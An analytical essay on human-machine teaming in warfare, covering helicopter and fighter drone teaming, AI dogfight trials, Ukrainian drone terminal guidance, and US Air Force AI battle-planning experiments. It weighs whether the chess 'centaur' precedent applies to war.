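DOT&E found that teaming still had "limited" effectiveness for both versions of the Army's Apache helicopter it tested in 2019. Sharing video required several organisations to coordinate technical details exactly before each mission. A newer teaming system worked no better than the old one even when the crew managed to connect. The newer helicopters found and attacked enemy radars at 4.5 times the rate of the older ones, but DOT&E attributed this to improvements in their own sensors.

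In the Army's more recent approach, the helicopter carries its own drones. Skelley (2026), in *New capability gives Apache ability to control complex unmanned systems*, describes an Apache launching a small Altius 700 drone, which can scout ahead while the helicopter stays away from enemy weapons. This could remove some of the coordination that caused trouble in 2019, because the crew would not have to borrow a drone from another unit. The account reports a successful launch but does not compare missions with and without the drone.

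### What one drone does to a crew's workload

A drone can give a crew better information while leaving them less time to use it. Durbin and Hicks (2009) studied this with ten Apache pilots in a simulator in *AH-64D Apache Longbow Aircrew Workload Assessment for Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Employment*. After two days of training, the pilots flew missions in pairs. One flew the helicopter, and the other, the copilot-gunner, handled the weapons and the drone.

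After each mission the pilots rated their workload from 1 (insignificant) to 10 (so high that they abandoned the task). They also estimated the workload of a comparable mission without a drone. Two experienced pilots watched each mission and gave their own ratings.

| Crew member | With drone, own rating | Without drone, own estimate | With drone, observers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot-gunner | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
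| Pilot flying | 2.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |

The copilot-gunners thought the drone made their work slightly easier overall. It gave them another sensor to manage, but its view from above made targets easier to find, and they reported engaging targets faster. Durbin and Hicks did not measure engagement times with and without the drone, so the faster engagement is the copilot-gunners' impression.

The observers rated workload much higher than the crews did. Their average rating for the copilot-gunner only just met the Army's goal of 5.0 or less, though it was well within the required limit of 6.0. Durbin and Hicks suggest that observers often give higher ratings because they can see mistakes that the crew miss. In this study, crews sometimes flew close to or over the targets. They also sometimes fired missiles when the helicopter and drone were in the wrong positions for the shot, a mistake that is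 only possible when working with a drone. The observers still rated all ten missions as successful.

Eye tracking showed that the copilot-gunners spent 49% of their time looking at the screen with the drone's video, 14% at the display for the helicopter's own targeting sensor and 6% out of the window. In the one mission flown without a drone, the copilot-gunner spent 78% of the time looking at the targeting display and 2% looking outside. Copilot-gunners therefore seem to have largely watched the drone's video instead of the helicopter's own, although a single mission without a drone is limited evidence for the comparison.

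Some copilot-gunners let the helicopter's sight drift, missed radio calls, or asked for control of the drone's flight path and then were too busy to take it. This may help explain why crews in Afghanistan let someone else fly the drone.

### How many vehicles one person can direct

If one drone can take up half of a gunner's attention, a pilot could hardly direct several in the same way. The number of uncrewed vehicles that a person can direct without results getting worse is the span of control. Researchers who study robots often estimate it with a formula called fan-out:

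fan-out = *N* / *I* + 1

*N* is neglect time, or how long a vehicle can work alone before it needs attention. *I* is interaction time, or how long the operator then spends instructing it. Suppose a drone can patrol for 90 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of instructions. While it patrols, the operator has time to instruct 90 / 15 = 6 other drones, for a total of 7.

This assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. In practice, a drone may wait while the operator finishes with another one, notices the request or works out what is going on. Adding a waiting time *W* gives

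fan-out = *N* / (*I* + *W*) + 1.

With 15 seconds of waiting, the number of drones one operator can handle falls by nearly half, to 90 / 30 + 1 = 4. A display that quickly shows the operator which drone needs help could therefore be as valuable as better software on the drone itself.

The formula also explains why the Apache gunners were so busy. A person who steers a camera by hand can leave it alone for almost no time, so *N* is close to zero and fan-out is close to 1. Telling a drone to search an area takes a few seconds, and the drone can then work for minutes without attention.

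Remote control can require more than one person per vehicle. When the US Army tested robotic combat vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020, two soldiers operated each robot from inside another vehicle. One drove it and the other handled its sensors and weapon.

A fighter pilot also has an aircraft to fly. If that leaves 40% of the pilot's time for uncrewed aircraft, the 7 drones in the first example fall to 2.8, or 2 in practice, even with no waiting. The formula also assumes that requests arrive at convenient intervals, but in combat the pilot and several of the drones may come under attack at once. Fan-out is therefore better treated as an upper limit on the span of control than as a safe number to plan for.

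Supervising more vehicles also gives the operator less opportunity to improve each one's decisions. In the first example, each drone gets 15 seconds of attention in every 105, or one-seventh of the operator's time. The operator can correct a mistake only if it lasts long enough to be noticed. Software that lets one pilot direct twenty aircraft would probably make the pilot's force more powerful, but the software would then make most of the decisions.

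### Uncrewed aircraft that fly with fighters

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are jet-powered drones designed to accompany crewed fighters. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, based planning on a fleet of 1,000, two for each of 200 future fighters and 300 F-35s. Two drones per fighter is well below the fan-out of 7 and fits the smaller number calculated for a busy pilot.

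In June 2026 the Air Force ordered the first production aircraft from General Atomics and Anduril, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The companies are to build at least 150 in total by the end of the decade. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace won options to provide the software that flies the missions. The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and still plans for 1,000 overall.

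The pilot is supposed to decide what the drone should do, and the software how to do it. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot worked this way with a single drone, Anduril's YFQ-44A. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the pilot gave high-level instructions, which the drone's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* adds that the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the combat tasks or details of the software.

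In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a cockpit tablet to direct an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone that stands in for newer ones. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports that a General Atomics vice president acknowledged it is very hard to manage a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons. For a February 2026 flight, engineers replaced the tablet with software that ran on the F-22, which the pilot used to send the drone on patrols and against simulated threats. In terms of fan-out, a better interface shortens the interaction time, but neither flight produced a published measurement of that time.

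Operators can direct uncrewed aircraft from the ground as well as from a fighter. *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* (Taylor) reports that General Atomics flew its YFQ-42A for more than four hours in February 2026 on mission-level commands from an operator on the ground. When Anduril's YFQ-44A began flying in 2025, the company said it would develop tactics for teaming with crewed fighters and for uncrewed operations without them (Taylor, 2025, *YFQ-44A collaborative combat aircraft begins flight testing*).

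A fighter pilot may have a more reliable connection to nearby drones than an operator hundreds of kilometres away, and may notice things the drones' sensors miss. But the fighter is expensive, and its pilot can be killed. A convincing trial would compare three forces of equal cost: fighters alone, drones directed from the ground or programmed in advance, and fighters with drones. The flights of 2025 and 2026 showed that the equipment works, which the Air Force needed to know first, but they made none of these comparisons, so they provide no evidence yet of augmentation, let alone synergy.

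War games give some idea of how commanders would use uncrewed aircraft. According to Ryseff, players often used them as decoys, as jammers, or to switch on radars and other equipment that would reveal their position. The enemy might well shoot them down in any of these roles. A drone that draws a missile away from a crewed fighter saves a life and an expensive aircraft. But the drone does not need a pilot's judgement to do that, so this benefit is not evidence that people and machines make better decisions together.

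Outside the United States, Nurkin and Siegel counted active programmes in Australia, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, Turkey and India in 2023. In Europe, Airbus's HTeaming system lets a helicopter crew control drones in flight, through either separate equipment or the helicopter's own mission system. Vertical reports that an Airbus H145 helicopter took control of a drone in 2018 and that Airbus and its partners demonstrated a full-scale system in an EU programme in 2024. Like the demonstrations with American fighters, these showed that crews could control drones but did not compare the teams' results with those of crews or drones alone.

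### Dogfights without a human pilot

Tests of AI pilots come closer to measuring what a machine can do alone. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight trials, in which companies' programs flew simulated F-16s against one another. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in all five simulated rounds.

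The conditions favored the program. Only guns were allowed, and the program received exact information about the position and movement of both aircraft, which a real pilot has to work out from sight and sensors. It also took head-on shots that safety rules forbid in training. Five rounds against one pilot don't show how it would have done against pilots in general, but the result was lopsided enough to show that a machine could beat a skilled person at this narrow task without human help during the fight.

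DARPA then moved the work to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly. AI programs first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 it fought practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. The two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other while closing at roughly 1,900 km/h. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but did not have to take over during the dogfights. The flights showed that an AI pilot could fight practice dogfights safely, but DARPA and the Air Force did not announce who won, so it remained unclear whether the AI was better than a human pilot.

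In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing extended such flights to combat beyond visual range, in which pilots rely on radar and missiles. Helsing's software flew a Gripen E fighter, with a safety pilot on board, in simulated engagements, including one against a real, crewed Gripen D. Helsing calls the software Centaur, but in chess a centaur is a human and a computer playing together, and this was closer to an engine playing alone. The companies did not publish a score that would show which side was better. DARPA has also begun a program on AI for groups of aircraft that fight at these longer ranges.

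None of these contests included a team. DARPA said it was teaching machines to dogfight so that the pilot could manage the wider battle while software handled the close manoeuvring. That division of work is reasonable, since a dogfight rewards fast reactions and exact control, and a battle also requires decisions about which fights to enter. To find out whether the division produces synergy, testers would have to compare AI aircraft directed by a pilot with the same aircraft following their own software's plan.

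### Ukrainian drones that finish the attack themselves

In some attacks in Ukraine, a person steers a small explosive drone for most of the flight and the machine takes over near the end. The operator steers by watching video from the drone's camera. As the drone descends towards a vehicle or trench, the ground or enemy jammers near the target can block its radio signal. The operator may then lose the picture in the last few seconds, when precise steering matters most.

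Automatic final guidance is meant to let a drone complete its strike even if it loses its signal. The operator finds a target, selects it on the screen and authorises the strike while the connection is still good, often from several hundred metres away. Software on the drone then tracks the target in the camera's view and steers into it.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, wrote in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful drone attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. She compared drones that people control by radio all the way to the target with drones that complete the attack themselves, so the figures are evidence of augmentation. However, they are ranges reported from the war, not results from a trial in which the same crews used both systems against similar targets.

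Estimates for drones without automatic guidance vary. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London estimated in 2025 that 60–80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the operator's skill. The 20–40% that did reach them is about twice Bondar's starting figure, though reaching a target is not quite the same as hitting it successfully.

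Final guidance cannot save a drone that the enemy shoots down or jams before the operator has selected a target. The larger improvement, from 15% of attacks succeeding to 75%, is therefore possible only if at least 75% of all drones launched get close enough to use guidance, and at least 60% would have come that close and then failed without it. That could happen where jamming around the target is the main problem. The gain must be smaller where most drones are lost earlier in the flight or operators cannot find targets.

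Another comparison, with drones steered through a long fibre-optic cable, would help to show how much of the gain comes from the software's steering. Both armies also use these drones, and because jammers cannot block the cable, the operator can steer until impact. If they hit about as often as the automatic drones under similar conditions, most of the gain comes from not losing the connection. If the automatic drones do better, the software is probably also steering more accurately than people do. The cable adds weight and limits range, so a commander might still prefer the software even if the hit rates were equal.

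The evidence again lacks a measurement of the machine alone, which here would mean a drone that takes off, finds a target, chooses it and attacks without an operator's help. Once software can attempt that whole job, researchers will need to test what a human adds by choosing the target. After that choice, an operator who has no signal to an automatic drone can neither correct it nor wrongly override it.

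## Human staff and AI software in battle planning

Planning is one of the few military tasks that people and software can each attempt alone from start to finish. Testers could therefore score a staff, a program and a team of both on the same problems, which nobody could yet do with Ukraine's attack drones. The US Air Force has come closest to this comparison in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), which began in April 2025.

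### What a battle manager decides

An air battle manager directs aircraft and other forces during an operation, from a ground station or a radar aircraft. To find out which parts of the job software could do, the Air Force divided command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. The 2025 experiments dealt with three of the 13, each of which leads to the next. Suppose a sensor detects an enemy missile launcher:

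1. The battle manager decides what to do about it. Destroying it may be possible, but the rules of engagement may allow only jamming or watching it.
2. The battle manager finds the best available weapon or other equipment for the task. The Air Force calls this "matching effectors".
3. The battle manager builds a course of action around that match by adding whatever else it needs, such as tankers, jammers and reconnaissance, and working out the timing.

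Even the second step can be slow. Capt. Steven Mohan, a battle manager, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that one task may need weapons on two aircraft, as well as an intelligence aircraft and a data link, and that finding them all takes time.

The finished course of action is still a proposal. Henley writes in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, an official Air Force account, that battle managers have no authority to order action in space or cyberspace, so they prepare such options for a general.

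### DASH 1: deciding what to do

In the first experiment, four companies and a team of Air Force programmers built software for the first of these decisions. American and Canadian battle managers ran a simulated battle with their usual tools, then a similar but not identical one with the new software (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*).

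With the software, the team's average decision time fell to one-seventh. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the people did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate.

These figures mix two comparisons. The gain in speed is a result for the team, but Col. Christopher Cannon, who led the experiment, attributed the extra problems and solutions to the software. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* described the doubling as an increase in what people could handle. That may also have happened, but Cannon did not report it.

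The battle managers also used the software second, after they had fought a similar battle. Practice may explain some of the seven-fold gain, but probably not all of it. Giving half the crews the software first would have shown how much practice contributed.

### DASH 2: matching weapons to targets

In July 2025, six companies and one military team had two weeks to write software for the second decision. They tested it in 45-minute simulations, where it gave battle managers a ranked list of weapons and other equipment for each task, often with reasons for the ranking.

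The software made recommendations in under ten seconds, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour. The software was about as accurate as people.

Estimates of the gain in speed range from 16-fold to 400-fold. Col. John Ohlund, who took over from Cannon, gave the lower one. Breaking Defense calculated the higher one in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), using figures from Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who said the software produced ten options in about eight seconds and a human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. By those figures, the software finished 120 times sooner and produced options at 400 times the rate.

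The Air Force has not explained the difference. If the 16-fold figure includes the time an operator took to read the list and choose, it is the more useful figure, because a commander also has to wait for the operator's decision.

### Reviewing a hundred options a minute

One company's software produced options at a rate of 6,000 an hour, or 300 for each problem. An operator would have 0.6 seconds to look at each one. At 30 seconds each, the operator would review 120 in the hour, or six per problem, and leave the other 98% unseen.

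The ranking therefore largely determines which recommendation the operator chooses. Ohlund said the software ranked its recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation. Whoever turns that intent into instructions for the software may affect the outcome more than the operator who picks from the top of the list.

If bad options occurred at random, a long list would be fairly safe. For example, if 70% of options were valid, an operator who read three would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one valid option, and would then only have to recognise it.

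But software errors tend to come in groups. Ohlund said that a single change to one company's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. One fault therefore caused roughly two-thirds of that company's bad recommendations. When such a fault affects the problem at hand, all the top-ranked options may share it, and asking for more options won't help.

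Claude gave an example of this kind of error in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software could propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud, which can hide the target from the sensor. The aircraft might be in range and the weapon powerful enough, so the plan would look sound to anyone who did not check the weather. Breaking Defense noted that subtle errors like this take more expertise to correct than blatant ones.

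Claude's criticism is compatible with the official finding that the software was as accurate as people, since people make such mistakes too. But the Air Force also reported that the software produced 30 times as many options as people did, which at the same error rate means about 30 times as many bad ones.

An operator who spots the infrared mistake once can reject every other option that contains it, without studying each one. But the programmers can then fix the fault, so this human contribution may not last beyond the next version of the software.

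Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, wants to keep the uses of AI narrow at first so that operators can still tell roughly what the results should look like, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*.

That approach gives up some of the benefit. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of the RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. For someone in his position, the most valuable option on the list may be one he would never have thought of, but he is least able to check options of that kind.

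### Errors of omission

A plan can also fail because of something it leaves out. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on mission analysis, in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a course of action. The staff works out its tasks, limits, assumptions and risks from a large set of orders and intelligence reports.

The researchers used ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve documents. Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the resulting briefs. The best model met 62% of them.

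Briefs from the main group of models included 58% of the points that a single document stated directly, 49% of those that required combining several facts, and 33% of those that the models had to infer. About 60% of the failures were outright omissions. In a scenario about protecting civilians in Cuba, one brief listed the regime's weaknesses and elsewhere called for the release of evidence of killings, but it never explained how protecting civilians would itself weaken the regime's control, a link the experts had marked as critically important.

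A reviewer could read that brief without finding a false sentence. To notice the gap, the reviewer has to know what a good analysis would contain, and may have to redo much of the analysis. That could use up a large part of the time the software saved.

The models also made errors of commission, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. They typically made three to five per brief, counted against a list the experts had drawn up. Giving the models more time to reason did not reliably improve their scores.

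Another language model graded the briefs. It agreed with four trained planners about as well as they agreed with one another, which was only moderately. The models scored higher without the 3,000-word limit on briefs, so some of the omissions were due to lack of space.

More importantly for the case for teams, the study had no briefs by human planners for comparison. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say a planning team would need a week or more to write one. Human staffs under the same word limit might have left out just as much, so the study does not show that people would fill the gaps it found in the models' work.

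### DASH 3: complete courses of action

In the third experiment, in September 2025, six companies and one military team built software to generate complete courses of action, and American, Canadian and British operators worked on the same kinds of problem. According to Henley's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an official account on the Nellis Air Force Base website, the operators took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met that standard.

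Ohlund explained several weaknesses of this comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The 97% is the best tool's score, while the 48% is for the staff in general. Picking the best tool after the test exaggerates how good it is. For example, if seven equally good tools each had an 85% chance of producing a viable plan, and each made 30 plans, the highest score would be about 93% on average. That 8-point effect is too small to explain the 49-point gap, but the average tool may have scored well below 97%, and the Air Force did not publish that average.

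Some of the problems were also unfamiliar. The standard Air Force tasks included planning an airstrike and rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, but other problems involved an unexplained electromagnetic signal or a disabled Navy ship adrift. Most of the operators had trained for air operations, and one had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They might have done much better on the routine tasks, and separate scores for the two kinds of problem would show whether they did.

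Everyone worked with unclassified approximations of the networks and weapons data that operators normally use. This material was new to the software too. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but under pressure the people often forgot or misremembered parts of it. The software's better recall is more a real advantage than a flaw in the test, and it would probably matter in war, when staffs also have to absorb a lot of new information quickly.

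The one-minute figure leaves out a great deal of preparation by the winning company, which had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into something its program could use. In a real operation, somebody would have to repeat this work whenever the data changed, unless software could do it too.

The test also gave the software little chance to repeat the cloud mistake from DASH 2. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (things the AI made up), but that does not rule out the subtler kind of error.

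Even with these caveats, the results show that a well-prepared program can beat people at producing workable plans for unfamiliar problems under time pressure, but they are not enough to conclude that software plans twice as well as a trained staff.

#### The missing team score

The Air Force published one score for people and one for the best tool, but none for people using the tool, though some operators did work that way. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, whom Henley quotes in the same account, said some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. If she is right, officers improved some plans that might already have passed the viability test.

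On the published measure, a team could beat the best tool by at most 3 percentage points, and only if officers fixed more unusable plans than they created by changing good ones.

An officer choosing from a list of plans has an easier task than the radiologists who overruled a mostly correct AI, because an officer who rejects a workable plan can pick another, while a radiologist who rejects a right answer is left with a wrong one. The officer does harm only by choosing or creating an unworkable plan, or by taking too long.

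Viability is also a low standard. Two viable plans for the same airstrike could differ greatly in how many aircraft they risk or how much fuel they leave for the next mission. An officer's judgement might be most valuable in choosing between them, but the published score would not measure how well the officer chose.

### The experiments of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three decisions in an experiment called MASH (Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Different companies' programs handled each step, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed the results between them.

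Errors can compound when programs are linked in this way. If each step is right 97% of the time, the errors are unrelated and nobody catches them, a plan produced in three steps is right 91% of the time. Over all 13 battle management decisions, the figure falls to 67%. People could therefore help by checking the work between steps, although each check would reduce the software's main attraction, its speed.

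The clearest measurement from MASH is one officer's account. Capt. Adam Sochia told Henley that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and a week later completed five or six in the same time with the software, or roughly one every ten minutes. The team had also had a week's practice by then, and nobody reported how many of the plans would have worked.

Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's part in the experiment, said that the number and quality of the courses of action rose remarkably in the second week. During that time, the programmers were improving the software and the operators were learning to use it, so the gains could have come from either or both. In July, Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*) that the data were still being analyzed and that early trends showed faster decisions.

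Another DASH experiment followed that month. Henley reported in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, published in September, that the testers compared runs with and without the companies' tools. They also used software to measure each run as it happened, a considerable improvement on relying on operators' impressions. Frost said a well-designed team could free up an operator's mental capacity, but Henley gives no times, error rates or workload scores.

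Ohlund said the experimenters were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Supporters of human-machine teams usually expect people to contribute most on such problems. Answers to them are also harder to score, because expert judges may disagree about which plan was better, as the planners who graded the *MA-Bench* briefs often did.

### A comparison from operations

Reports of AI in real operations seldom include a comparison, but one from Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran, does. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports Senate testimony by Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, about a tool that passes threat warnings to aircraft crews.

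The tool converts top-secret intelligence into a form that crews with a lower clearance may see, and sends it to the cockpit or drone control station. Conley said this took two to three seconds with the tool and would have taken people 20 to 30 minutes. That difference could be decisive for a crew flying towards a missile battery.

However, the task is to pass on information, not to plan. Conley also said the command had data indicating the tool had saved many aircraft, but Seck's report includes no figures for losses with and without it, or for how often it sent crews wrong information.

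### Which comparisons the trials support

The published results cover the three conditions unevenly:

| Experiment | People alone | Software alone | People with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Baseline for speed, output and errors | Over twice as many problems, three times as many valid solutions | Decisions seven times as fast |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Three options in about 16 minutes | Ten options in about 8 seconds, similar accuracy | Tested, but no separate score published |
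| DASH 3, September 2025 | 48% viable, about 19 minutes | 97% viable for the best tool, under a minute | No score published |
| MASH, May 2026 | One task in 50–60 minutes (one crew) | No score published | Five or six tasks in the same time |
| DASH, July 2026 | Tested, no figures published | No score published | Tested, no figures published |

The evidence that software plans faster than people is strong, because the differences are far too large for the weaknesses of the tests to explain. DASH 3 also gives some evidence that the best software produces better plans, at least on unfamiliar problems. The DASH 1 result and Sochia's account suggest augmentation, meaning that people plan faster with software than without it.

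None of the experiments shows that a team plans better than the software alone, so Frost's January 2026 prediction that teams would beat both people and machines went beyond the published results. Those results are equally consistent with a person improving the software's plans, making no difference or only adding delay.

### From writing plans to choosing among them

In the experiments, battle managers with software started from a ranked list and mostly checked, adjusted and chose, instead of searching for suitable weapons and building a few plans themselves. Col. Jonathan Zall, who developed the Air Force's list of 52 decisions, told DefenseScoop that he wants AI to do most of the computing and leave people more time for moral decisions and creative solutions.

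Ohlund described the same change in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* as a move from in the loop to on the loop. In his usage, a person in the loop helps create the decision, while a person on the loop makes the final choice after the computer has sorted and ranked the recommendations. Elsewhere, "on the loop" usually means only that a person can step in, so a promise to keep people on the loop could mean that an officer must approve every plan or just that an officer can object.

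Choosing a plan can contribute less than writing one, even though it sounds like the more senior job. The writer affects every part of the plan. Picking the third of six ranked options over the first improves the result only if the third is better, and if the ranking is good, it usually won't be.

The Air Force could measure this at little extra cost. For each problem in a future DASH experiment, judges could score the plan the software ranked first and the plan the officers finally sent to the commander, without knowing which was which. The officers' contribution would be the difference between the two scores, minus whatever was lost by taking extra minutes.

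## Whether the chess precedent carries over to war

People have drawn two opposite forecasts about war from the chess record. Optimists argue that teams beat machines at chess because people and engines had different strengths and a good way of combining them, and that war rewards the same things, so teams should beat machines there too. Sceptics argue that better engines later ended whatever advantage the chess teams had, and that military teams should lose theirs too as military AI improves.

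Each forecast depends on a different similarity between war and chess. The hopeful one holds only if a person's judgement and organising ability still help against an army. The sceptical one holds only if machines can improve at war as they did at chess, through practice that is easy to repeat and has a clear measure of success.

### The hopeful case

*Weak Human, Strong Force* (Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues, 2022) applies Kasparov's formula about weak players and better processes, which it calls "Kasparov's Law", to war. It concludes that the force that best uses algorithms to help people decide will win future wars, rather than the one with the most computing power. Kasparov responded to that conclusion on Twitter with "Bingo", and his website reprinted the article.

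They use "weak human" to mean someone who lacks an expert's skill but understands the machine's rules and limits. They therefore want military entrance exams to test how well recruits interpret data and follow a machine's logic.

In one of their examples, a program reads hundreds of refinery maintenance notices and thousands of cargo manifests, finds planned shutdowns and delayed tankers, and reports that a hostile country is preparing economic blackmail. An analyst who knows what kinds of delay the program found, and how unusual they are, can judge whether the delays have a more ordinary explanation.

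People can also trust a machine too little. The F-16 fighter has software that takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Early versions sometimes pulled up for no reason, so many pilots switched the software off, and some still distrusted it after it had become reliable. Pilots left it on for most missions only after several orders from above and a turnover of personnel.

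In that case the better process was to leave the machine alone. Phillips-Levine and colleagues suggest removing operators who keep overriding their AI without cause. The advice is sensible, but as a machine improves, it applies to more of the machine's decisions. Eventually a person following a good process has very little to do, which is roughly what happened in chess. Phillips-Levine and colleagues also base a general law on the 2005 tournament, although an unaided engine had won a major freestyle event five years before they wrote.

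Scharre's 2015 version had the same problem, because it depended on hybrid teams still being the best at chess. He no longer believed this by 2023, when he said in the U.S. Army War College's *AI*, a podcast discussion with Sparrow, that engines had become so good at chess that "the human just gets in the way".

Scharre still supported using centaurs in war, and his main reasons never depended on chess. As Sparrow and Henschke summarise them, machines still struggle with complex, unexpected situations and with moral judgement. In the podcast, Scharre added that a real enemy can do many more clever and nefarious things than a chess opponent can. The label is also still in use even though the chess result no longer holds, and Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* applies it to strategic planning.

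### The sceptical reply

Sparrow told Scharre that the history of chess and other games is a good place to look for the future of command, because in those games machines have overtaken people at the kind of thinking commanders do. He and Henschke argue that once an AI system is good enough, soldiers who overrule it will endanger themselves and those around them, so its advice will have the force of an order.

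The weak point in this argument is the step from "improving" to "will overtake". Chess engines improved under unusually good conditions. A program can play millions of games against itself under exact rules, and each game ends in a definite result. Sparrow and Henschke recognise this difference, and think machines would already direct operations better than people if war were only a matter of moving units on a screen or maximising a score. In their view, the obstacle is that military simulations still poorly represent weapons, units, terrain and the people who live there.

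How far either forecast applies to war therefore depends on particular differences between war and chess, and these don't all favour the same side.

### Hidden information and deception

A commander, unlike a chess player, sees only some of the enemy's forces. This does not necessarily favour human intuition, because machines have done well at games with hidden information. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) cites programs that beat professional poker players and a method that worked for Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see what the opposing pieces are. Scharre adds the computer games StarCraft 2 and Dota 2, in which AI has reached and sometimes exceeded human level.

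Hidden information alone therefore keeps the person useful only slightly longer. But the unknowns in these games come from a known list. A poker player does not know which cards an opponent holds but knows all 52 cards in the deck, whereas an enemy in war may have a weapon that nobody has thought of.

People have a better chance to contribute when the enemy tries to deceive. An enemy who knew about the program in the refinery example could publish false maintenance notices, and the program might accept them all. An analyst could ask why a hostile state was announcing its plans so openly.

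People are also easy to fool, but they fall for different tricks than machines do. A team benefits from this difference only if it looks again when the person and the machine disagree. Deception prolongs the person's usefulness for as long as the difference lasts.

### Changing rules and scarce data

The rules of chess stay the same during a tournament, but in a war the enemy introduces new weapons and governments change what their own forces may attack. A program trained under the old conditions may carry on as before. If people adapt sooner, they are useful until programmers have updated the machine, and again after the next change. For example, if an enemy changes its methods every 60 days and an update takes 20, people are useful in this way one-third of the time. If an update takes 5 days, that falls to one-twelfth.

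The argument that war's changing rules keep people useful assumes that people adapt immediately, which is optimistic. Some of the problems in the Air Force's DASH 3 planning experiment were new to both the officers and the software, and the best software still produced workable plans about twice as often as the officers. Changing rules probably do keep people useful for longer, but by less than supporters of teaming tend to assume.

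Human-machine teams may outperform machines alone for longer in war than they did in chess, because data on war is scarce. Major wars are rare and differ from one another, so a program has few real examples to learn from and nothing like the millions of practice games available to a chess engine. Realistic simulations would remove much of the human advantage that comes from this scarcity.

The scarcity affects people too, since few American officers have fought an enemy with comparable forces. Sparrow also doubted that generals would keep their skills if machines took over command in real wars. An army that relied on its generals as a backup might find them out of practice.

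### No agreed score

Chess players agree on what counts as winning, but governments and generals often disagree about what a war is for. Ryseff bases much of his case for human dominance on this difference. He writes that an algorithm can calculate that a country is able to defeat an adversary, but will never understand which adversaries the country should defeat, or why.

Deciding what a war is for is probably the most durable human role, but it doesn't show that human-machine teams outperform machines alone, because there is no agreed measure on which to compare a minister making that decision with a machine. According to Scharre, Kasparov has come to a similar view of people's place in chess, and now describes the person as a shepherd who chooses the right AI system for each job instead of sharing its decisions.

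Many tasks further down the chain of command do have a clear score. A missile, for example, either hits the ship or misses it. Sparrow and Henschke point out that in some areas every enemy tank, submarine or fighter may be a legitimate target, so the program only has to tell them from civilian vehicles. The lack of an agreed score therefore does much more to prolong the need for human generals than for human gunners.

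### Cut communications

A chess player who teams up with an engine sits next to it, but a drone operator depends on a communications link that an enemy can jam. An army that expects jamming has a strong reason to let the drone finish an attack on its own, as some Ukrainian drones do in the last seconds. Losing the link therefore shortens the time during which a remote operator is useful.

Jammed communications may prolong the period in which people on the spot improve on what machines can do alone. A crew that has lost contact with headquarters can still look out of the window, while its software may be working from positions that are hours old. Jamming also makes the instructions people give before a mission more important, because they may be unable to change them once it starts.

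### A blind spot in Go programs

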